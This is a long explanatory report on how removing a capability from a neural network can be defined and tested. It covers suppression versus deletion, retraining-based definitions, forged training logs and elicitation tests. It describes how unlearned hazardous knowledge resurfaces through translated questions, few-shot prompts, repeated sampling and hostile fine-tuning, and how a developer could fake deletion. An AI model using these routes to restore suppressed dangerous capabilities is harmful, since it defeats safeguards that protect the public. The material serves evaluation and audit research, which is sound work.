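# What It Means to Remove a Capability from a Neural Network: Behavioural, Information-Theoretic and Mechanistic Definitions

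## What is removed, from what, and who checks

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it loses something it learned in training, such as a private person's details or the ability to help with a cyberattack. Developers use it when a privacy law, copyright claim or safety concern applies to something a model has already learned, and retraining the model from scratch without the offending material would cost too much. This report calls the network before the change the original model and the network after it the edited model. Much of the trouble in the field arises because engineers, lawyers and regulators use the word "removed" for several different outcomes, and an edited model can achieve one while clearly failing to achieve another.

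### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple computing nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the number that represents the strength of a connection between nodes. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can have many billions of weights. They stay fixed while people use the model, and they hold whatever the network keeps from its training. The weights are not organised like a database, with a row for a given person's birthday. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers have no clean way to find a single training example among the weights and delete it.

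Activations are the numbers that a network's nodes compute while turning an input into an output. The network computes them afresh for every input, so a question about Paris produces different activations from a question about prime numbers. An observer who can read the activations may find a fact in them that never appears in the output.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the most expensive. The developer feeds the network a huge amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets slightly better at predicting the next word. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so developers don't want to repeat it for every deletion request.

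Fine-tuning is further training on less data and for a narrower purpose, such as adapting a general model to radiology or making a chatbot more polite. Most practical unlearning methods are also fine-tuning, and they train the network not to give the unwanted answers. An outsider might use further fine-tuning to bring those answers back.

### Examples, facts and abilities

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines *machine unlearning* as selectively removing the influence of specific training data, "such as to remove unwanted capabilities or knowledge in a foundation model". This definition combines three targets: the influence of particular training examples, a fact, and a general ability. Removing one does not necessarily remove the others.

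The influence of training examples is the easiest target to state. The developer has a list of documents, the forget set, and wants a network unaffected by them. The rest of the training data is the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that only this goal should be called "machine unlearning", because the request defines both what to remove and what the result should resemble. The result should resemble a retrained model, which is a network that went through the same training without the forget set.

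A fact is harder to specify, because nobody may know which documents the model learned it from. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) studies the case where someone wants a model to stop reproducing a song or a book but doesn't know which passages in a corpus of a trillion tokens cause the copying. Choosing the forget set by matching words and phrases, which seems natural, often led to weak unlearning. Choosing it with the evaluation in mind stopped the copying almost completely, but also damaged the model's output on material outside the removal request. The boundaries of a fact are also unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

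A general ability corresponds even less closely to any list of documents. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability when its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and small changes of wording have little effect on the result. Under this definition, a capability can also be latent, meaning that the right prompt or a direct adjustment of the activations will bring it out. Attempts to bring it out are called elicitation. If no elicitation works and only new training would produce the ability, it is absent.

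In practice, removing one of these targets can leave another in place. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trained its model on worked mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and must now unlearn them. If the edited model fails on exactly those problems but remains strong at mathematics, it may well have kept most of what it learned from the solutions. Whether it ought to lose that skill depends on whether it would have learned it from the rest of the data anyway. Conversely, a model can have a capability without having trained on the most obvious source of it. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only openly licensed pictures, with no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse among them. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because he appears in people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World.

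### A date the model will not give

A chatbot might learn that a judge was born on 14 March 1961. If the judge complains, the developer might fine-tune the model until it politely refuses every request for the date. The model could still answer "Pisces" when somebody asks for the judge's star sign, which reveals roughly when in the year the judge was born.

This is suppression, because the capability no longer shows in the outputs people checked, but they can restore it from what the network still contains. Removal would mean that the network no longer contains what it needs to produce the date. Its answers could still be right by chance, since even a network that had never come across the judge would name the right month about one time in twelve if made to guess.

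*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) deliberately creates a case in which models stop giving facts they still store. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to stop giving the answers for 48 of them. The facts therefore had to survive in the frozen layers. For comparison, Kaleem also trained versions that had never seen those 48 people. Tests were scored on how well they distinguished the two kinds of model, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect separation. Tests of the models' answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58, so an evaluator who relied on them alone would have wrongly concluded that the facts had been deleted. Tests that read the activations or trained the models further scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

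Suppression left one trace in the models' outputs, visible to an observer who could see probabilities as well as words. Before it had learned the facts, the smaller of the two models typically gave a person's true city a probability of about one in 8,000. The suppressed versions gave it around one in a trillion or lower. General damage from the extra training may explain part of the drop, but Kaleem found a further drop specific to the people the models were trained to forget.

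Kaleem deliberately built the models to suppress capabilities, but ordinary methods often have the same result. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied 12 major unlearning methods to image classifiers, then adjusted features in the intermediate layers to see whether the "forgotten" class would come back. With most of the methods, it came back at high rates. Suppression and removal are still not distinguished in official language. In their table of safeguards, Bengio and colleagues describe unlearning as training meant to "actively suppress" harmful capabilities and, one sentence later, as a way of "removing" them.

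### The four blanks in a removal claim

"The model no longer knows the date" sounds like a complete statement. It has four blanks in it:

1. The target: which examples, fact or ability should go, and where its edges lie.
2. The observer's access: outputs only, activations, weights, or the means to train the network further.
3. The standard of comparison: what the edited model should look like if the removal worked.
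4. The tolerated residue: how much of the target may remain before the claim is false.

Access depends largely on how the developer releases the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text and outputs text through a hidden procedure. That procedure may include filters, so a user who sees a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the network. With an open-weight model, people get the complete weights and enough code to run them. They can read every activation and, given some data and computing power, fine-tune the network as they please. An auditor might have intermediate access, reading activations on the developer's premises without taking away a copy of the model.

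Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, turn most of this into a formal test. They write V for a score of the target's remaining influence and require

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε(p)

for every route p by which the target could resurface, every access condition a, and every time h at which someone checks after the edit. The tolerance ε is the fourth blank. The edited model must also stay useful and must not change much elsewhere. Xu and colleagues want the thresholds fixed before anyone judges success, and they do not let a developer turn a failure into a pass by declaring the failed component out of scope. Even so, passing supports the claim only for the routes, conditions and times that somebody tested.

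What is removed, from what, and who checks are separate questions, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) combines them into a single scale, with behavioural suppression at the bottom and "true forgetting" at the top. The survey defines true forgetting as equivalence to a model trained from scratch without the forget set, and says this holds against every class of attacker, including those who have the weights. That claim is too strong if attackers can train the model further, because an attacker with the missing documents can train the retrained model on them, much as its developer could have done.

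### Two requests that need different definitions

If the judge's complaint is that the developer used personal records without consent, the target is a set of training examples. The natural standard is a model retrained without them, and the tolerated residue is whatever that retrained model would also do. The request has not failed if the model can still guess the judge's age from the dates of a legal career. Bogen and colleagues note that such inferences may be acceptable where the data behind them was obtained with proper consent. The observer is a regulator or the judge, but their access should extend beyond outputs, because a refusal does not show whether the records still affect the weights.

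Other privacy complaints concern false output. Fortune (2024) reported that the campaigner Max Schrems had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him, and that OpenAI had told him this was impossible. The case page *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, from noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, listed the resulting complaint as still pending in late 2025. A wrong date may not come from any document, because a network can make one up from what it has learned about other people. Deleting every record of Schrems might even make the dates it gives less accurate. His complaint calls for checking the output, and suppression could be an adequate remedy. Bogen and colleagues recount that the EU's highest court accepted a similar remedy in 2019, when it held that Google should remove certain links from its European search results without necessarily having to delete the underlying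 data. How the EU's right to erasure applies to trained models remains unsettled.

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and promises that the model cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon. The developer has to remove an ability, which doesn't correspond to any list of documents. Bogen and colleagues observe that a person can derive formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary high school chemistry curriculum, which hardly anyone would want to delete. Researchers usually measure the ability with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks, so one possible standard is a score no better than guessing. The score is a proxy for the real concern, how much practical help a malicious person could get.

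How thoroughly harmful knowledge must be removed depends on who can access the model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) suggest in *SoK* that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may only require suppressing outputs. This seems right for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but it is nearly backwards for published weights, because anyone can download the network and fine-tune it to recover suppressed knowledge. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. It also cites an experiment in which filtering biohazard text out of the pretraining data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning than methods applied after training.

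Even a model that never saw the dangerous text may not be good enough. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, in models of up to a billion parameters. Models pretrained with both data filtering and active suppression of the subject were substantially harder to teach it through fine-tuning than models pretrained with filtering alone. So for hazardous knowledge, a developer can reasonably aim for a model that is harder to teach than a retrained one. That would be a mistake for the judge, because a network with an unnatural gap where one person's birthday should be, like the one-in-a-trillion cities in Kaleem's experiment, reveals that somebody wanted the date removed.

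### Measuring what is left, with a coin

The fourth blank needs a unit of measurement. Information theory provides bits of mutual information, which measure how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Ann tosses a fair coin, and Ben looks at it and tells Carla how it landed. Before Ben speaks, Carla's uncertainty is exactly 1 bit, the amount in one fifty-fifty question. Now suppose that Ben is unreliable and reports the right side only 90% of the time. When Carla hears "heads", heads becomes 90% likely. The uncertainty left in a two-way question whose answers have probabilities p and 1 − p is

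H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which gives 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.47 bits for p = 0.9. Ben's report has cut Carla's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information between coin and report is about 0.53 bits. In general, with X for the coin and Y for the report,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

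The information in Ben's report falls faster than one might expect as his accuracy drops towards 50%. If he is right three times in four, the report carries only 0.19 bits, and if he is right half the time, it carries none. If he is always wrong, it carries the full bit, because Carla can reverse it. Mutual information measures what the best possible listener could work out, so it is still one bit even if Carla believes Ben and loses every bet. Retelling the report cannot add information. If Carla passes Ben's 90% accurate report on to Dan but reverses it one time in ten, Dan's version matches the coin 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits.

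Researchers define removal in different ways. Some compare the edited model with a retrained one, while others check that it fails every test they can think of. Some measure the information in the weights as a whole, or the information that a probe, a small classifier, can read from the activations. Others count the data, training steps or bits needed to restore the capability, or find the mechanism inside the network and delete it. All of these definitions run into difficulty when the deleted fact follows from facts that the model keeps.

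## Matching a model that never saw the data

Under the oldest formal standard for removal, a successful edit should produce a network that could be mistaken for one retrained without the data. This standard is appealing because the rest of the training data determines how much the model should know about the judge, so nobody has to decide.

### Comparing distributions over models

Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order, so a developer who retrains twice without the judge's records gets two different networks. Retraining can produce a range of networks, some more likely than others. Comparing one edited network with one retrained network therefore reveals little about whether unlearning and retraining tend to produce the same results. The standard instead compares the probability distribution of networks produced by retraining with the distribution produced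 by the unlearning procedure.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition. It takes its form from differential privacy, a guarantee that any one person's data barely changes the result of a computation. A procedure U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning for a training procedure A if, for every training set D, every forget set S within it and every set R of possible networks,

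Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] + δ

A(D) is the original model. A(D ∖ S) is the model that the same training procedure produces from the data without the forget set. U(A(D), S, D) is the edited model, which U produces from the original model using the forget set and the training data. R can be any set of weight settings, so it can represent any test someone might run on the finished network. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, one can exceed the other by up to about 10.5%, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. The number δ allows a small extra difference in absolute probability. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

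For the judge, let R be every setting of the weights under which the network gives 14 March 1961 as the date of birth. Suppose that 0.3% of retraining runs produce such a network by luck, and that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. Then at most 1.105 × 0.3% + 0.1%, or about 0.43%, of editing runs may produce one. The first inequality also sets a minimum of about 0.18%, so a procedure that always returns a network that refuses to answer fails, because that network never gives the date.

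Many methods aim for the more easily measured goal of a small distance between the edited weights and those of a retrained model. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, show that networks with similar weights can behave very differently. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, a change of at most 2% by the usual measure of distance. The altered networks disagreed with the originals on between 24% and 99% of test images.

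Certified indistinguishability from retraining does guarantee something about outputs, although Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. R can be the set of all networks that produce a given output, so two procedures that satisfy both inequalities must produce that output about equally often. However, the definition sets no absolute limit, so if retrained models often do something objectionable, an edited model may do it just as often.

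A developer can meet the standard exactly by planning for deletion. One way is to split the training data into separate portions, train a network on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion request means retraining only one network. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can apply this method afterwards to a model trained in the usual way. For large language models, developers can rarely afford one retraining, let alone enough to estimate a distribution. Researchers who have a retrained model often compare only its outputs with those of the edited model, which is a weaker test. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes for full retraining as long as researchers name them. Examples include repeating only the fine-tuning stage, or using the last copy of the model saved before the disputed data came in.

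### What a perfect match still knows

Because the standard is relative, an edited model can meet it and still answer most questions about the forget set. A measure from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman shows when to expect this. The memorization score of a training example is the probability that a network gets the example right after training on it, minus the probability that it gets it right after training on everything else:

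mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f from A(D)] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f from A(D ∖ {xᵢ})]

Here f is a trained network, xᵢ is the example and yᵢ is its label. Suppose an image classifier labels an ordinary picture of a cat correctly with probability 0.95 if it trained on the picture and 0.90 if it did not. The score is the difference, 0.05. If the picture was mislabelled "chair", the network might give that label with probability 0.95 after training on it and 0.10 otherwise, for a score of 0.85.

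If the ordinary cat is removed perfectly, the model should still recognise it nine times in ten. An evaluator who expects the model to fail will reject a correct result, and a developer who keeps training until it fails has trained it too far. The mislabelled cat is the only one whose training label the model should almost never reproduce after removal.

The score covers one example at a time, so it can mislead when many examples are alike. If the training data contains a hundred copies of a photograph, each copy scores about zero because the network learns the same thing from the other ninety-nine. Deleting all hundred could still change the network's answer completely. Differential privacy has a similar limit. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a model trained with that guarantee already satisfies the unlearning definition for any single record, without any edit. But the standard bound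 grows with the number of records, so ε = 0.1 for one record becomes ε = 10 for a hundred, which allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000.

Some of a capability may remain even when accuracy falls. Alkhatib and colleagues compared an original and a retrained classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the forget set was 84% for the original and 33% for the retrained model. Each model also produced sets of candidate labels, calibrated to include the right label about 95% of the time. On the forget set, the two models' sets included the right label almost equally often. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since an unsure model can keep the right label in the set by listing more labels.

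### Patterns that no single record carries

Bogen and colleagues trace what remains after retraining to a difference between data that the training process observes directly and patterns latent across many examples. Retraining can remove the observed data that a developer lists, but it can't target a latent pattern, because a pattern isn't an item the developer can list.

Their main example is Spiderman. Suppose a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of him it can find and retrains the model. The new model may still be able to draw him, perhaps because the remaining photographs include people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. The developer could widen the forget set to include comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form. That might well remove the ability to draw Spiderman, along with much of what made the model useful. Alkhatib and colleagues generated recognisable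 pictures of SpongeBob with CommonCanvas, the same openly licensed image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse.

Private facts can survive in the same way. A developer may retrain a model without a woman's medical records, but the remaining data may still cover many people like her. A user who enters her address and some demographic details could then get a correct inference about her health. A model can also infer a withheld fact from hints scattered across many documents.

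Retraining can still serve as the standard for the judge, who objected to the use of particular records. But these problems are a reason not to call it the "gold standard" for everything, as the field habitually does. The comparison depends on how well the forget set is chosen, and for Spiderman somebody has to decide by hand what belongs in it.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues respond by separating two problems. They call the (ε, δ) standard *untraining*, because it reverses the effect of training on particular examples. They reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behaviour, and they define it using a different reference model. Let S_full be every example of the behaviour in the training data, and let S be the few representative examples that the developer has. A procedure unlearns the behaviour if its result, U(A(D), S, D), is indistinguishable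 from A(D ∖ S_full), a model trained on no examples of the behaviour.

They illustrate this with a set of simple shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set holds two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets both circles right, because several other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because fewer stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, and still gets the other shapes right. This illustration assumes that a model can't classify circles or stars if it never trained on them, and the Spiderman example suggests that this won't always hold.

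If the forget set contains every example of the behaviour, the two goals coincide. Otherwise a method can achieve one and fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which untraining methods failed catastrophically when the developer had found only some of the corrupted examples. The goals also need different tests. A membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data, suits untraining. But the attack can fail to detect any of the forget set in a model that still retains knowledge of the subject from other examples.

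The weak point of the new definition is S_full, because the forget set doesn't determine it. Two circles and a star could stand for "circles and stars" or for "everything except squares". Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition a sketch. S_full is even harder to identify for large language models, because researchers often don't know what is in the training data, and the examples in their forget sets may never have been in it. The definition also excludes abilities so general that no natural subset of the data teaches them, such as detecting edges in images.

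It's unclear which side of that line the most worrying abilities fall on. If ordinary chemistry lessons contribute to the ability to make a toxic molecule, then S_full must either include those lessons or omit some of the data that produces the ability.

### A dispute over one word

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the goal that Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They would use other names, such as suppression, refusal or editing, for everything else. Both groups tried to clear up the same confusion in 2026, but they use "unlearning" to mean different things.

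This confusion has affected how some papers use TOFU, a widely used benchmark that compares the edited model with a retrained one by the probability each assigns to the right answer relative to wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers left out the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question would score very well by that measure.

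Yoon and colleagues consider several reasonable objections to reserving the word. One is that in many deployments the danger is disclosure, so it may be enough that the model doesn't answer. They agree where controlling outputs is the whole aim, but want that called something else. Another is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model. They reply that an expensive standard is still a distinct one, and that researchers who can't test against it should make a different claim. A third is that a retrained model may be a poor target, since it may make up answers where it now lacks evidence, or answer correctly from a duplicate elsewhere in the data. They reply that both are expected results of deletion.

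The most practical alternative is to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues could accept this if each qualifier came with a definite guarantee. Triantafillou and colleagues are less willing to accept it, because "data unlearning" could describe either the procedure's input or its output.

Alkhatib and colleagues would drop retraining as the goal. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is certified not to reveal them over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal private information about that person. Under their definition, the developer picks a rule for grading outputs. The edited model must then pass on retained material with probability at least 1 − α and fail on forgotten material with probability at least β.

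They concede that data protection law concerns the use of data as well as outputs, and that such guarantees usually assume people's questions resemble the ones used for calibration. The second concession is serious because a person trying to extract deleted material has every reason to ask unusual questions.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the developer has received a request like the judge's or one like Schrems's. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) has plainer names for the two tasks, and either would be more informative to a regulator than "unlearning". "Record deletion" removes the influence of a training record, and "content erasure" makes a piece of text unrecoverable, whatever its source.

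### The same weights from different data

Suppose the developer claims to have retrained without the judge's records and hands the weights to a regulator. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the regulator can't confirm this by examining the weights, because the same weights can result from training with or without a given record.

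Their argument starts from the way networks learn. At each step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, the program takes a batch of examples. For each one it computes the change in the weights that would reduce the error, and then it applies the average of those changes. Different batches can have the same average: 2 and 4 average 3, and so do 1 and 5. A real batch has to match on every weight at once, which is much harder, but large batches help because their averages crowd around a common mean. Thudi and colleagues show that the probability of a batch's update lying at least a distance t from that mean is at most

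σ² / (b t²)

where σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary and b is the number of examples in the batch. With σ² = 1 and t = 0.1, the limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000.

A dishonest developer can use this to fake a retraining. The developer takes the log of the original training run and, at every step that used the judge's records, replaces the batch with one that would have produced nearly the same update. The weights stay exactly as they were, but the log no longer shows any use of the records. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They drew replacement batches of 1,000 at random and kept the best, which matched the original step to within a distance of about 10⁻⁶.

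They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that a developer can prove it only by opening the process to an audit. This rules out any definition that counts a model as unlearned because its weights are close to those of some retrained model. The (ε, δ) definition is less affected because it already describes a procedure. Two procedures can produce the same weights with different probabilities, so one may satisfy the definition while the other doesn't, and a regulator who has only the weights can't tell which one the developer ran.

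Later criticism has mostly focused on the forged log. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, asked whether a verifier who reran the log would notice the forgery. Rerunning even an honest step rarely gives exactly the same result, because graphics chips can add numbers in a different order and round differently. For a similar digit classifier, this noise was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip, so an error of 10⁻⁶ would be a hundred times larger than the noise. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest noise in most number formats, and about 100 times in the least precise one.

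Forgery is harder to detect in the judge's case, because the forger may need to replace only one example in a large batch. In this setting, Suliman and colleagues found that the forger's error ranged from close to the noise to nearly five orders of magnitude above it. The forger also has to succeed at every step where the record appears, including early ones, when a single example tends to affect the weights more.

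The verifier also has trouble knowing how much noise to allow. Rerunning an honest developer's log on a different type of chip could produce differences of up to 10⁻⁶, so a verifier who allowed only 10⁻⁸ could wrongly accuse them. Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, would allow no error. This can work if the verifier has the original hardware and software, but is often impossible otherwise.

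*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) bounds the volume of possible data points that could imitate a given point to within a tolerance t. Under mild conditions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as t^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the point barely changes the update. With d = 10 and r = 2, halving the tolerance cuts the bound by a factor of 16. Picking points at random would almost never produce a forgery. Forgers search deliberately, though, so the result protects the judge only if the points they find are unusual enough for a statistical test to detect, as Dixit and colleagues expect.

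Forging a log without being caught therefore looks harder than it did in 2021, at least when the developer has kept a complete log and somebody competent reruns it. None of these replies makes it possible to prove deletion from the finished weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) follows the route Thudi and colleagues recommended. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known forging methods.

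Evidence that the developer produces for itself deserves more suspicion. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes that a developer show how much less probable a text is under the edited model than under the original. A large drop for deleted texts and a small one for the rest would count as evidence of deletion. Where a method doesn't produce that gap, they train the edited model directly to widen it. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts the answer, and a filter rejects any draft that is too much less probable under the edited model. By their measure, this system is as auditable as a retrained model, although it still uses the original weights, which the judge's records helped to shape.

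## Failing the task under every test

On a behavioural definition, a developer has removed a capability if the edited model fails at the task. Most unlearning research judges success this way, and an evaluator can run the test without a retrained model or the developer's training logs. How much a failure proves depends on whether the evaluator tried one fixed set of questions, many rewordings of them, or everything a determined person might do.

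### A low score on one set of questions

The weakest version of the definition requires the model's score on a fixed benchmark to fall below some threshold. For a four-option test such as WMDP, the natural threshold is the 25% expected from guessing. Such a test is easy for anyone to run and repeat, but it covers only those questions in that format. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a low score on a standard benchmark shows suppression against people who see only outputs and don't adapt to the defence, but it isn't evidence of security.

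A model can also fail a task because it is broken. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a manner of answering, such as rudeness, from models. Two standard methods scored about 74 and 75 out of 100 for forgetting, but only about 1 for response quality. The forgetting score excluded responses too garbled to grade. A third method made the model less likely to reproduce its old rude answers, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 because the model gave new rude answers instead.

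### Rewording, translating and asking again

A stronger definition requires low accuracy over a whole class of wordings and languages. A model can fail this definition even if it scores low on the original questions. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) edited a version of Llama 3, an open-weight language model, with a method that trains against the unwanted text while keeping other behaviour close to the original. The model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 71% to 3%, but it scored 37% when they translated the same questions into Hindi. In a separate experiment on general biology, accuracy fell from 70% to 12%, then rose to 40% when five solved chemistry questions came before each biology question.

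The evaluator also has to decide how many times to ask. Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always takes the network's most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so a user who repeats a question may get a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

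Each S is a score from 0 to 1 for how much one answer reveals, and E is the average over repeated trials. If an answer either reveals the secret, with probability p, or reveals nothing, the expression becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that reveals the secret 1% of the time has a 47% chance of revealing it at least once in 64 attempts.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage rose sharply with the number of samples, k, for almost every method on three benchmarks, even in models that appeared not to leak under greedy decoding. Part of the reason is that the first token of the answer may be the only improbable one. Once random sampling produces it, the network often gives the rest of the answer high probability. They also propose a method that repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds its most revealing answers to the forget set. On TOFU, this method almost eliminated leakage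 over 128 samples.

### What a thousand failures prove

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from some collection, and the edited model never gives the judge's date of birth. If the model gives the date with probability p on a random prompt, the probability of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3%. More generally, n failures and no successes give a limit of roughly 3/n.

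That limit may not be very reassuring, because at a rate of 0.3%, a million such prompts would produce about 3,000 disclosures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need to see about three million failures in a row.

The limit also applies only to the collection that the prompts came from. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a wording that always works, the evaluator has about a 90% chance of missing it in a thousand draws. But users don't draw their prompts from that collection, and anyone who learns the wording can succeed every time. The draws must also be independent, so a thousand light rewordings of one question can't replace a thousand different prompts.

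*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports on a model that developers had edited to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the edit had worked, but for 38% of the questions, the upper limit on expected leakage, calculated from sampled answers, was above 10%. The samples therefore could not rule out leakage of 10% on those questions, though the actual leakage may have been lower.

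### The strongest test in a stated class

The strongest behavioural definition covers the best procedure available, however rarely anyone would come across it by chance. Let 𝓔 be a stated class of elicitation procedures, and let s(M, e) be the success rate of model M when a tester uses procedure e. The capability is gone, up to a tolerance ε, if

max s(M, e) ≤ ε, taken over every e in 𝓔

The weaker definitions are special cases of this one. If 𝓔 contains only the benchmark's own prompt, the definition reduces to the fixed test. If 𝓔 contains a list of rewordings and translations, it reduces to the test that Llama failed in Hindi.

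Because the claim concerns the maximum score over all procedures, it is easy to refute and very hard to establish. A single successful procedure shows that the capability remains, but a failure does not rule out success with another procedure, so the highest observed score is only a lower limit on the true maximum. If 20 procedures, fixed in advance, each fail 1,000 times out of 1,000, the evaluator can be 95% confident that all 20 success rates are below about 0.6%. This result does not limit the success rate of any procedure that the evaluator did not run.

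Researchers often define removal by the worst case but measure the average. Li and colleagues call a persona inaccessible if its expected expression stays below a tolerance for every prompt that requests it and every suitable question. They test this by averaging results over 250 combinations of prompt and question. By their formula, a model that was as rude as possible in 10 of the 250 cases and perfectly polite in the rest would score 96 out of 100 for forgetting, although it would violate the definition at any tolerance.

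When the class of tests includes further training, the evaluator must also decide when to measure recovery. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that recovery of forgotten answers can peak partway through training and then decline. An earlier benchmark had measured recovery after one pass through each dataset, and by that measure text on the forgotten topic restored the most. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues instead took the highest value across all training steps, most of that advantage disappeared.

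The choice of 𝓔 can change how methods compare. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compares a conventional unlearning method with one that keeps a capability in a separable part of the network from the start of training. Lower scores mean better removal. Before elicitation, the conventional method scored 0.84 and the modular one 0.77. After hostile fine-tuning, they scored 0.98 and 0.86, so the conventional method lost nearly all of its effect and the gap between the two widened.

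If the class of tests is too wide, though, no model meets the definition. A tester could put the answer in the prompt, or train the network on it, and wrongly conclude that the network already had the capability. Running the same procedure on a model that never had the capability helps to distinguish ability the procedure reveals from ability it adds. If both models reach 40%, the edited model's score probably reflects the procedure more than any capability that survived the edit.

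*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) narrows the class in another way, by counting an attack as successful only if the forbidden capability rises above one threshold while the model's ordinary usefulness stays above another. This makes sense if attackers want a good general assistant that will also help with forbidden tasks, but much less sense if they want a single dangerous answer and don't care whether the model remains useful afterwards.

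### Whether the model tried

All these definitions are based on counting failures, but a model can fail at something it is able to do. Similarly, a person who refuses to play the piano may still be able to play it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, base their account on this difference between failure and inability. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried.

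Under their full definition, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which, across questions, its output is reliably correct when that output is best explained as directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing tokens. "Trying" is shorthand for producing output that is best explained this way, and doesn't require the model to have intentions.

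One proposed way to test whether a model's correct answer comes from a capability is to change the input. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to always say "57" would also get the original sum right, but it would fail this test by answering "57" to 24 + 34, so its correct answer isn't evidence that it can add.

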